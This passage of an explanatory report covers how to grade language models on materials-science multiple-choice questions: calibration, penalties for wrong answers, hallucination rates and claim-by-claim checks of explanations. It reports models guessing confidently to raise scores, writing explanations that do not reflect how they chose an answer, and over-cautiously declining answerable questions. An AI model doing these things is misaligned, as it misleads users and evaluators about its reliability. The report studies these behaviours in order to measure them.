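Reply 2 in the earlier list was "Certainly B", with no working. One correct answer cannot show that this confidence was unwarranted, though a grader may feel that it was. Suppose two models both often write "certainly", and one is right 99% of the time when it does, the other 60%. Either could easily have written reply 2, but the correct answer is 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, times as likely from the more reliable model, so it counts slightly in favour of the confidence.

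A confident error is stronger evidence that a model is unreliable. The unreliable model is wrong in 40% of the answers it calls certain, compared with 1% for the reliable model, so it is 40 times as likely to give a wrong answer like Reply 6, "Certainly C". This still isn't proof, because the reliable model would make about ten such errors in a thousand answers it called certain, and a grader who looked for them would find them.

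To show that confidence was unwarranted, a grader can collect many replies that say "certainly" and calculate what share are right. A few dozen replies give only a rough estimate.

Repeating a question can also expose overconfidence. If a model answers "certainly B" six times and "certainly C" four times, at least four of the ten replies are wrong, whatever the answer key. Rewording the question works the same way. For example, the answer to the copper question should not change if the stem gives the grain sizes in nanometres. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this idea in AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

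A grader can spot a faulty reason in a single reply. In reply 5, the model correctly chose B, but its reason was an iron carbide film that nothing in the question supports. That reason gives no grounds for confidence in the answer. The fault does not show how often the model is right on such questions, so the grader should record it as a faulty reason, not a calibration error.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

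*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* tested how closely a model's consistency across repeated answers is related to its calibration. Consistency is easy to measure, which makes it an appealing substitute for calibration. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti ran 25 models on four materials tasks, before and after fine-tuning, and asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

Two of the tasks required a name or category. In one, the model assigned a compound to one of seven crystal systems, which are classes of atomic arrangement. In the other, it completed statements from a database of facts drawn from materials papers. In the other two tasks, the model had to predict a number from a chemical formula. One number was the band gap in electronvolts (eV), which is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. The other was the dielectric constant, which describes how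 strongly a material responds to an electric field.

On the naming tasks, the base models' answers were inconsistent and mostly wrong. They got 2–6% right on the database and 13–39% on crystal systems, where guessing would get about 14%. Fine-tuning raised the best scores to 68% and 66% and made the answers more consistent, reducing entropy by 25–99%.

However, the models' accuracy did not match their consistency. The entropy of Zephyr-7B, a small model, fell by 99% on the database task, so it gave practically the same answer every time, yet it was right on only 57% of the questions. An evaluator who treated this repetition as 100% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.43, whereas stating 57% confidence throughout would lower the score to 0.25. Venugopal and colleagues suggest using high entropy on such tasks as a signal to abstain or call in a person. This is sensible, but the Zephyr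 result shows that low-entropy answers also need checking.

Consistent but wrong answers were clearer in the numerical tasks, where models tended to repeat nearly the same number before fine-tuning even though it was far from correct. Their typical error on band gaps, which ranged from 0 to 8 eV, was 1.3 eV for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 eV for Llama-2-13B. Fine-tuning reduced the best model's error to 0.70 eV, but its effect on consistency varied. On band gaps, entropy roughly doubled for GPT-4o and fell by 92% for Zephyr-7B. The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned models as inconsistent, while its introduction says that their false confidence remained. The evidence for consistent but wrong numbers is therefore strongest for the base models.

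Entropy is also a crude measure for numerical answers, because 1.50 and 1.51 count as different answers. Ten different predictions between 1.50 and 1.59 eV have the maximum entropy. Ten predictions of 3.0 eV have zero entropy, even if the true value is 1.5 eV. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures consistency, not calibration to true probabilities.

The same thing can happen on a multiple-choice calculation. A model that makes the same unit error every time would choose C on the copper question in all ten runs. Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary from run to run.

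### Hedges that help and hedges that don't

A hedge helps the reader if it names something the question leaves open that could change the answer. Suppose the copper question had left out the Hall–Petch coefficient. "About 49 MPa, if the coefficient is close to 0.071" would be a better reply than a plain "49 MPa", because it shows the metallurgist which missing value to look up.

Reply 3 is "Probably B, though the relation fails for very small grains". The caveat is true but irrelevant to grains of 1 micrometre, so a grader should give it no credit. The reply should still get the mark for choosing B, the correct answer.

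The word "probably" needs separate treatment because it may refer to the model's own reliability. If a model gets one calculation in five wrong, "probably" is a reasonable qualifier even when the calculation itself has a definite answer. Whether the word is appropriate depends on how often the model's "probably" answers are correct. If 98% of them are, the model is underconfident, which is also poor calibration.

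Reply 4, "B or C", avoids choosing, although the stem contains everything needed to decide between them. The two options differ by a factor of three, and the reply names no missing fact. It does rule out A and D, and picking B or C at random would earn half a mark on average. Similar wording could be the best answer to a question with two defensible readings. For example, "B if the grain size is a radius, C if it is a diameter" would point out a gap in the question if the stem were unclear and the two readings gave those answers.

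Reply 7, "I cannot tell which option is right", is an abstention. The question gives all the data needed for the calculation, so this is a failure of competence. Unlike reply 6, though, it doesn't mislead anyone. Graders may dislike hedged wording in itself, and a marking scheme has to guard against that.

### A price for wrong answers

Plain accuracy gives replies 6 and 7 the same mark, 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule that separates them. The evaluator chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1, tells the model what it is, and gives

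- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected mark for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t.

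A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The formula gives 3 for a threshold of 0.75, although the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

Some exams have long used a mild version of this rule, commonly deducting a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a four-option question. Setting t/(1 − t) = 1/3 gives t = 0.25, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then earns nothing on average, since 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0. A candidate who can rule out one option still gains an average of 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 of a mark by guessing among the other three, even though the guess is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

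Kalai and colleagues include India's GATE among the exams that use or have used penalties for wrong answers. The MaScQA questions come from GATE, so scoring models only by their share of correct answers leaves out a penalty that the human candidates faced.

The table applies these rules to five of the earlier replies. The squared error is one answer's contribution to the Brier score, calculated here with "certainly" as 99%, "probably" as 75% and "B or C" as 50% for each option.

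| Reply | Plain accuracy | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.75 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: "Certainly B" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 3: "Probably B, though …" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4: "B or C" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6: "Certainly C" | 0 | −0.33 | −3 | 0.98 |
| 7: "I cannot tell" | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The threshold marks separate a confident error from an abstention, but they are the same for "certainly" and "probably". The squared error differs between the two words, and reply 2 scores better on it because B happened to be right. If the model's "certainly" answers were often wrong, averaging over many questions would reverse that ranking. Neither measure distinguishes a useful caveat from an irrelevant one, so someone still has to read the hedge.

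### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected mark than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models keep producing confident falsehoods. Developers want high scores on well-known tests, and models score higher on those tests by guessing than by abstaining.

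Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The model that guesses has the higher accuracy, 70% to 60%. If each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, both models score 60. If each wrong answer loses a full mark, the model that guesses scores 40 and the one that abstains still scores 60.

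Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few tests for false claims will not change what developers aim for while the main tests still reward guessing. They want the main tests to adopt confidence thresholds and state them in the instructions, so that the penalty for a wrong answer is clear.

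Stated thresholds also let the evaluator check calibration without asking the model for percentages. The evaluator runs the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model answers fewer of them as the penalty rises. Suppose it answers 80 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and gets 64 right, which scores 64 − 16, or 48 marks. If it gives the same 80 answers at 0.9, where each wrong answer loses 9 marks, it scores 64 − 16 × 9, or −80.

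"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some falsehoods arise from pretraining as well as from scoring, because some facts follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similar reasoning applies to a measured property that appears in a single materials paper and that no general rule predicts. Penalising wrong answers can encourage the model to abstain on such questions but cannot supply the missing value.

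One objection to penalising wrong answers is that many of them are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, a model that is 95% sure of a false mechanism will rationally state it. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in the training text are a separate cause of wrong answers. A penalty does not prevent these answers, but it lowers the score enough for an evaluator to notice them.

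Penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer still scores 95% under plain accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, it loses 9 marks on each faulty question and does not gain the mark it deserved, so its average falls from 1 to 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. At a threshold of 0.5, it would still average 0.90. A severe penalty is therefore a poor choice for a new test that few people have checked.

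Discouraging guesses can also make a model too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain eliminated unwarranted answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer. The test was small and the models are now old. Under the threshold rule, with a threshold of 0.5, a model that abstains when it has a 90% chance of being right gives up an expected 0.8 marks.

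The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between uses for a general test. A laboratory can be more specific. If a wrong answer leads to a failed furnace run that costs nine times what a right answer saves, the appropriate threshold is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out degrees of error and most kinds of hedge, but they consider these three categories better than a scheme without "I don't know".

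The argument is weakest where it moves from incentives to behaviour. The paper proves that guessing raises the expected score under accuracy-only scoring and shows that such scoring is common. It does not report an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and their models guessed less. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading, but it relies on much the same reasoning about incentives.

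### How often current models guess

At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for avoiding wrong answers. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 5% of the total score on how well a model avoids them on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and another 10% on accuracy on the same test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, science and other fields.

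Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The rate's denominator includes every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
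|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 1.1 |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | 14% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 51% | earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92% | earlier |

The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for the two older OpenAI models come from its September report (2026). Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October, so the rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models have begun to guess more. The fall from 92% to 51% was measured on the same questions, with no loss of accuracy.

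GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model with that rate that answered 65% of questions correctly would be wrong on 59% of the other 35%, or about 21% of all questions. A model can also guess readily and still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy among the models tested.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, the net score is a − h(1 − a). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. The net score is more informative than the hallucination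 rate alone, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

These rates don't carry over directly to a multiple-choice materials exam. Someone who doesn't know a fact has little chance of guessing it without options, but at least a one-in-four chance with four options, so guessing is more tempting. The rates also count every wrong answer, including those that come from a firm misconception. HLE-MultiChoice, part of the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, is a closer precedent for a materials test. It takes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline.

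### Caution that cost marks

On FrontierMat, where most problems have several correct options, overconfidence usually means choosing too many options. Chen and colleagues found that 83% of the general-purpose models' readable wrong answers to these problems included at least one option that the study did not support. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an average of 3.03 options, while the answer key had an average of 2.33. GPT-6-Astra was more cautious. It chose all the correct options plus a wrong one on 19% of the problems, against 35–49% for each of the other four general-purpose models. However, it left out correct options on 30%.

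The same model, GPT-6 Astra, guessed on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly. A model can guess less often on some kinds of questions than on others, so a materials evaluator needs to measure how often it guesses on materials questions.

The graphene and copper problem from the previous section shows how a model can lose marks for being cautious. GPT-6-Astra declined to infer the withheld strength from the contribution of the finer grains, writing that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". The evidence does have a gap, and Chen and colleagues note that interpreting the reply depends partly on whether the evidence is sufficient.

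The model's caution about the strength only partly explains its score of 0.5. Adding only B, the correct statement about the strength, would not have raised the score, because the model had also rejected statement E, that load transfer to the graphene was the main source of strength.

Rejecting E was also defensible. The increase in dislocation density would add roughly 65 MPa of strength, according to a standard formula with typical constants for copper. That is half of the total 130 MPa gain the researchers measured, so a careful reader could doubt the study's conclusion that load transfer contributed most.

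GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 hedged less convincingly on the carbon-fibre problem. Neither chose the statement that the new plastic's strength was within 10 MPa of 223.1 MPa, on the grounds that this "requires the withheld i-CF tensile measurement". Yet both chose the statement that the strength was below 220 MPa, which depends on the same measurement. There may have been good reason to consider the narrower claim less likely, but the reason they gave would rule out both claims.

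FrontierMat's format cannot record how confident a model is in each statement. A model that gives statement B a 50% chance of being true and one that is certain B is false both leave B out of their answers. If the evaluator asked for a probability for each statement instead, and B were true, the undecided model would have a squared error of 0.25 on B and the other model an error of 1.

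## Checking the explanation for unsupported claims

A grader has to check the claims in a model's explanation separately, because neither the mark for the chosen option nor a measure of confidence tests the model's reasons. On the copper question, "B: 0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa" and "B, because an iron carbide film forms at the grain boundaries" earn the same mark, and a model could give either answer with 99% confidence.

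### Claim by claim

One verdict on a whole explanation is hard to defend, because a paragraph can contain five true sentences and one invented one. A grader can take the explanation apart instead:

1. Split it into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "Finer grains strengthen copper by blocking dislocations" contains two, one about the effect and one about its cause.
2. Mark the claims on which the answer depends. If the explanation would no longer give a reason for the chosen option without a claim, the answer depends on that claim.
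3. Look up each claim in the question, then in the source study if there is one, then in the established literature.
4. Label each claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or uncheckable.

A claim is supported if the grader finds evidence for it, contradicted if the evidence goes against it, and unsupported if a proper search finds no evidence either way. It is uncheckable if it is too vague to look up ("grain boundaries play a key role") or concerns something the grader can't access, such as unpublished data.

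*Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to audit mathematical solutions in a similar way. The model must divide a solution into steps, find the earliest flawed one, and mark the reasoning as flawed even if the final answer is right. Flaws include guesses, skipped steps, arithmetic errors and misused formulas. Looking for the earliest flaw makes sense in materials science too, because later claims often depend on it. But unlike a line of algebra, a claim about what forms at a grain boundary can't be verified without evidence from outside the text.

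The table shows the procedure applied to replies 1 and 5 from the earlier list, and to reply 3, "Probably B, though the relation fails for very small grains".

| Reply | Claim | Where the grader looks | Does the answer depend on it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coefficient is 0.071 MPa m^0.5 | question | yes | supported |
| 1 | The rise equals the coefficient times the change in 1/√d | literature | yes | supported |
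| 1 | 1/√d goes from 316 to 1000 m^-0.5 | calculation from the question | yes | supported |
| 1 | The result is 49 MPa | arithmetic | yes | supported |
| 3 | The relation fails for very small grains | literature | no | supported |
| 5 | An iron carbide film forms at the grain boundaries | question and literature | yes | unsupported |
| 5 | The film accounts for the rise of 49 MPa | question and literature | yes | unsupported |

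Reply 1 is a single line of arithmetic, so the grader has to write out the claims it implies. Another grader might find three or five claims.

Labelling reply 5 also takes some judgement. The stem does not give the alloy's full composition, and some copper alloys contain iron, so the grader cannot rule the film out. If the stem had listed the elements and left out iron or carbon, the claim would be contradicted.

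The film's effect on strength is safer to label "unsupported" than "contradicted". The Hall–Petch calculation reaches 49 MPa without including the film, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because the Hall–Petch coefficient is a measured constant that impurities at the boundaries can change. A film could in principle contribute to the coefficient's value, though nothing suggests that one does.

### Two measures

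The labels yield two numbers for a set of replies:

- claim support rate = supported claims / all claims
- flawed-reason rate = correct answers that depend on at least one unsupported or contradicted claim / all correct answers

Replies 1, 2, 3 and 5 chose B. Five of their seven claims are supported, so the claim support rate is 71%. Only reply 5 depends on an unsupported claim, so the flawed-reason rate is one in four, or 25%.

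Reply 2, "Certainly B", gives no reason, and reply 3 gives a caveat but no reason for B. If the grader counts only correct answers with a reason, the flawed-reason rate doubles to one in two. An evaluator should therefore also report how many correct answers had no explanation to check. Uncheckable claims should stay in the denominator of the claim support rate, because dropping them would let a model improve its score by being vague.

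Each measure has a weakness that the other helps to correct. If a model added eight true textbook sentences to reply 5, eight of its ten claims would be supported, but the reason for choosing B would be no better and the flawed-reason rate would not change.

The flawed-reason rate tends to penalise models that show more of their working. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being faulty. An answer that depends on three claims has a 14% chance of containing a fault, and one that depends on ten has a 40% chance. A model that writes out every step could therefore look worse than one that gives a single line, even if its claims are just as reliable.

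### False, misapplied, untested and invented

Two explanations can get the same label for different reasons, and the reason affects how a grader finds the fault and how much harm the fault does.

False mechanisms are the easiest faults to find because they conflict with established evidence. For example, any textbook on the subject would contradict the claim that smaller grains strengthen copper by letting dislocations travel further.

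A real mechanism may not apply to the case in the question. Iron carbide films form at grain boundaries in some high-carbon steels, so a grader who searched for the phrase would find plenty of papers. The grader would find the error only by checking the conditions, in this case the alloy's composition. In other questions, the relevant condition might be temperature or grain size.

Evidence from chemistry suggests that strong models often make this kind of mistake. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,180 multiple-choice questions built from published papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction and an observed effect, and offers four explanations based on different parts of the structure. A chemist read the reasoning behind the wrong answers on 600 of these questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, and in 100 of them it recognised the relevant parts of the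 structure and applied plausible chemistry but picked the wrong part as the main cause. Only 10 errors came from misreading the image.

Supplying the structural features and the relevant chemistry fixed most of the other errors, but not these. Some of the questions are also hard for people; a chemist who answered without seeing the source papers got 60 of the same 100 right. The study covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a correct answer comes with a misapplied mechanism.

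Other claims are plausible but untested. For example, apparently nobody had studied the mechanics of the eucalyptus gumnuts that Luu and Buehler discuss. A statement that crossed fibres stop cracks in the gumnut's wall would therefore be unsupported, however sensible it sounded, because it would present an untested idea as known. The same idea could be valuable as a suggestion for an experiment, so "crossed fibres may stop cracks, which a fracture test could show" should get a better label than the flat statement.

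An invented source can make a claim look supported. Luu and Buehler trained an early version of BioinspiredLLM on raw article text, and its replies included the phrase "In our previous study" and references to nonexistent figures. These disappeared when they trained the model on question-answer pairs instead, but they saw no large difference in content between the two versions' replies. The later version's claims still needed checking, even without this visible warning sign.

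Checking a citation therefore means confirming that the source exists and then that it supports the claim. The second check takes longer, but it catches real papers cited for claims they don't support. Luu and Buehler also gave BioinspiredLLM a searchable database of articles, which let them trace an answer to the passages the model had retrieved. This makes checking quicker, although the model's answer can still misrepresent those passages.

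### What FrontierMat counts as unsupported

Chen and colleagues use "unsupported" in a different sense in their analysis of FrontierMat, the test based on real materials studies. They apply it to any answer option that is not in the key, which they describe as an outcome the study did not report. Such an option may be false, or it may just not be what the researchers concluded.

How clearly a study contradicts an option depends on what the option is about. On a problem about ceramic temperature sensors, GPT-6-Astra chose a statement that two activation energies both fall as the copper content rises. The study contradicts this, because the researchers measured one of them rising from 0.113 to 0.195 eV. An option that names a different main mechanism from the one in the study is less clearly contradicted, because later experiments might support it.

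Of the general-purpose models' readable wrong answers to problems with several correct options, 83% included at least one unsupported option. In 49%, the model chose every correct option but failed to reject a plausible, unsupported one. Another 34% included an unsupported option and also missed a correct one, and the remaining 17% only left out correct options.

These percentages count the options chosen, not the claims in the explanations. They don't show whether a model rejected an option for a bad reason, or accepted it for a good reason even though the experiment turned out otherwise.

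The earlier FrontierMat problem on carbon fibres in a polyamide plastic shows that a sound explanation can also accompany an incomplete answer. In one version of the material, the manufacturers polymerised the whole composite at once, and the plastic bonded to the fibres more strongly than in any other version, at 130 MPa compared with 117.6 MPa for the best version with coated fibres. Despite its stronger bond, this composite broke at a lower stress than the coated-fibre version, 214.2 MPa compared with 223.1 MPa. The study attributes this to voids that formed during polymerisation.

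GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all explained why a stronger bond does not necessarily make a composite stronger. Only GPT-6-Sol also chose both correct statements, that the strength was below 220 MPa and that it was within 10 MPa of 223.1 MPa.

A grader would label the models' general point about bonds and strength as supported. That point is consistent with a weaker composite but doesn't determine how much weaker, so neither statement follows from it. Checking claims for evidence reveals false and invented statements, but the grader also has to check whether the supported claims are enough to reach the answer.

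### Similar wording and true statements

Looking up every claim is slow, so some evaluators use a program to measure how similar the model's explanation is to one written by an expert. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) did this for bioengineering in *BioEVAL*. Experts from 22 research groups wrote multiple-choice questions and explained why each option was right or wrong. The results cover 21 models and the 359 questions that remained after a review.

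Each model received each question twice. It first returned only a letter, then received that letter with the question and explained all four options. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right option 90% of the time, but the most accurate models' explanations typically had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the experts' explanations.

To calculate the similarity, a program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It matches each of the expert's sentences with the closest sentence from the model and averages the similarities, which gives the coverage. Doing the same from the model's sentences to the expert's gives the precision. The score is then

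similarity = F1 × (1 − contradiction),

where F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision), and the contradiction term is another model's estimate of how likely the matched sentences are to contradict each other. With a coverage of 0.7, a precision of 0.5 and a contradiction of 0.1, F1 is 0.58 and the similarity is 0.53.

A score near 0.5 does not mean that half of the explanation is true. Ye and colleagues warn that embeddings barely reflect the size of a number or the direction of an effect. "The strength rises by 49 MPa" and "the strength rises by 490 MPa" would have similar embeddings. The contradiction term is meant to catch conflicts, but it treats a statement as neutral if the expert's explanation doesn't mention it. An expert explaining the copper question would have no reason to mention iron carbide, so the explanation would not contradict the iron carbide film in reply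 5. The words "grain boundaries" might even make the invented sentence more similar to the expert's explanation.

Another part of BioEVAL, in which models wrote abstracts for published papers, shows how much similarity can come from the topic alone. Ye and colleagues compared the original abstracts of different papers and found an average similarity score of 0.43 for pairs on the same research question and 0.22 for pairs from different subfields. One paper had found that growing stem cells on a soft surface suppresses their tendency to form scar tissue. Google's small Gemma-3-4B model wrote an abstract in which the soft surface enhanced that tendency, and it scored 0.38. A much more accurate abstract of the same paper scored 0.69, so the score reflects quality to some extent, but the abstract with the reversed finding still received more than half as many points.

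The measure can also undervalue a good explanation. For example, a short calculation may be correct and sufficient but share few sentences with an expert's paragraph about dislocations. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and format can affect the score. They have not compared the score with human ratings of the explanations.

Averaging over the four options also hides differences between their scores. If a model's explanations of the three distractors each score 0.6 and its explanation of the correct option scores 0.2, the average for the question is 0.5.

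In *Mechanisms of Matter*, Pu, Lin and Chen (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from papers on nanomaterials. One question contained the term "interfacial energetics", which did not appear in its source, and a group of cooperating models changed it to "interfacial interaction". Across the questions, these revisions raised the average similarity to the sources only from 0.829 to 0.839. The averages cannot show whether there was little to correct or the similarity measure hardly changes when the models correct a mechanism.

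The reference explanation may itself be wrong, especially if a language model wrote it. Cheung and colleagues report that two doctoral students reviewed a sample of the long model-written answers in MSQA and found about 93% correct, relevant and coherent. An explanation that closely matched one of the remaining answers would get a high similarity score for repeating its faults.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) gives one mark for the chosen option and has a language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 10 against a reference. A grading model can detect a reversed effect that a similarity score misses, but its own reliability needs checking.

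### Right answers with wrong reasons

Researchers have audited the reasons models give for correct answers mainly in medicine. In 2024, Jin and colleagues examined how GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, answered medical image quizzes. According to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), the model gave flawed reasons for more than a third of the questions it answered correctly.

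Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues ran a larger check of this kind on Spain's national exam for specialist medical training. They used 108 questions for which physicians had published comments on individual options. They asked four models with downloadable weights to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A grading model then compared each reason with the physician's comment and labelled it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. Vague and irrelevant reasons were counted as wrong.

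| Model | Correct answers checked | Share with a distractor rejected for a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% |

One question described a former smoker whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, on the grounds that it does not usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, and the physician had rejected it because it would not produce the swelling so suddenly. A student who relied on the model's explanation would learn something false about fibrosis, even though the diagnosis was right.

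The models' confidence did not help identify correct answers with wrong reasons. On average, it was no lower for these answers than for correct answers with sound reasons, and for Qwen3-14B it was slightly higher.

The percentages are rough estimates. No physician checked the grading model, and it made at least one clear mistake. In a question that asked for a true statement, one option said that a high level of protein in a patient's urine was unlikely. Several models rejected that option because a high level was likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the grading model marked three of the models wrong. The four tested models are also small and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

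Unlike the flawed-reason rate, this measure counts a bad reason for rejecting any distractor, whether or not the answer depended on it. For example, a doctor can correctly recognise lung cancer from the patient's history but give a false reason for ruling out fibrosis. If the doctor had reached the diagnosis by elimination, that false reason would have been part of the argument.

*oMeBench* (2025) tested whether models could work out the steps of organic reactions, and found cases in which they reached the correct product through implausible steps. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 20.8% were skipped steps and 7.3% broke the rules on how many bonds an atom can form or how charge must balance. A multiple-choice question about the product alone would miss these errors.

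Questions about individual steps can catch unsupported claims in an explanation. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on recent science olympiads, describes a chemistry problem that required the key intermediate structures in a reaction. Google's Gemini wrote about a plausible-sounding mechanism but did not give the structures, and scored 0 out of 6 points.

The closest evidence from materials science concerns metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic molecules. *MOF-Sleuth* (2026) presents a model that looks for errors in computer files describing these crystals. Experts who reviewed the files blind agreed with 93% of its verdicts on whether a file was faulty. For the faulty files, it named the right type of error in only 70% of cases. A second pass that left every verdict unchanged raised the share with the right type of error by 24 percentage points,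 an improvement in the explanations that a test of the verdicts alone would not have shown.

A model can also choose the correct option after faulty working. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculate a slightly wrong result and then pick the nearest option. On the copper question, a model that miscalculated the result as 52 MPa would still choose "about 49 MPa". Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 1% of the faulty outputs from the models that did it. More often, models guessed first and then wrote reasoning that contained errors. On one set of true/false questions, this accounted for about 96% of the faulty outputs from Google's Gemma.

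### Whether the explanation produced the answer

A faultless explanation may still have played no part in the model's choice of answer. A language model writes its reply in order, so if the letter comes first, the written explanation cannot have caused it. The model may have worked out the answer internally, or in reasoning the user does not see, and then described that work accurately. It may also have picked B because of a bias towards that letter, then produced the standard Hall–Petch calculation to go with it. The text would be the same in both cases, and every claim in it would be supported.

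BioEVAL uses two calls so that the model gives its answer letter before its explanation. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the explanations as accounts written after the fact, not as evidence of how the models reached their answers.

When a model has to give its reasons first, they can influence its answer, sometimes considerably. On the 108 medical questions, Gemma-3-27B got 77% right when it returned only a number, but 62% when it had to give a reason for every option before answering. The other three models lost 4 or 5 percentage points. If an evaluator takes the accuracy from one kind of prompt and the explanations from another, the explanations may belong to different answers, so both should come from the same replies.

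Even when a model gives its reasons first, its answer may not follow from them. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review, and add that models struggle to explain why distractors are wrong. They also cite experiments in which people rated models' explanations above those of paid human writers, and in which explanations misled users when the model was wrong. A persuasive explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model reached its answer by sound reasoning.

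The claims are worth checking even if they didn't produce the answer, because a false claim can still mislead a reader. To test separately whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, an evaluator can change "49 MPa" to "155 MPa" in the model's working on the copper question and let the model continue from there. If it now chooses C, the answer followed the written result. If it chooses B and points out the error, it has checked the working. If it chooses B without comment, something other than the written result determined its choice.

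## Human graders, grading models and a marking scheme

A human grader or a grading model has to label each claim in an explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Two materials scientists may disagree about the same claim, and a reply's length or tone may affect a grading model's labels. An evaluator therefore has to check the graders' labels as well as the replies.

### What a grader needs

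An expert grader needs the answer key, the source behind it and a written rule for borderline cases, and should not know which model wrote the reply. The grader uses the key to mark the chosen option and the source mainly to check the explanation, because no expert knows every material on a broad exam. A steel specialist can check the Hall–Petch relation from memory but would probably have to look up the structure of a turtle's shell.

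Luu and Buehler asked their specialised model, BioinspiredLLM, to write multiple-choice questions about biological materials and answer them. In one answer, the model stated that turtle shells have a hollow structure that absorbs energy on impact. Luu and Buehler note that "porous" is arguably a better word, and they coloured the answer grey for ambiguous instead of green or red.

A strict grader could fail this answer, because a hollow object and a porous one have different structures. A lenient grader could pass it, because pores can also absorb energy. Both decisions are defensible, so the graders need a rule before they start, such as:

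- If the right term can replace the wrong one without changing the chosen option or the reason for it, pass the answer and note the wording.
- If the wrong term would lead a reader to a different option, calculation or experiment, label the claim contradicted.

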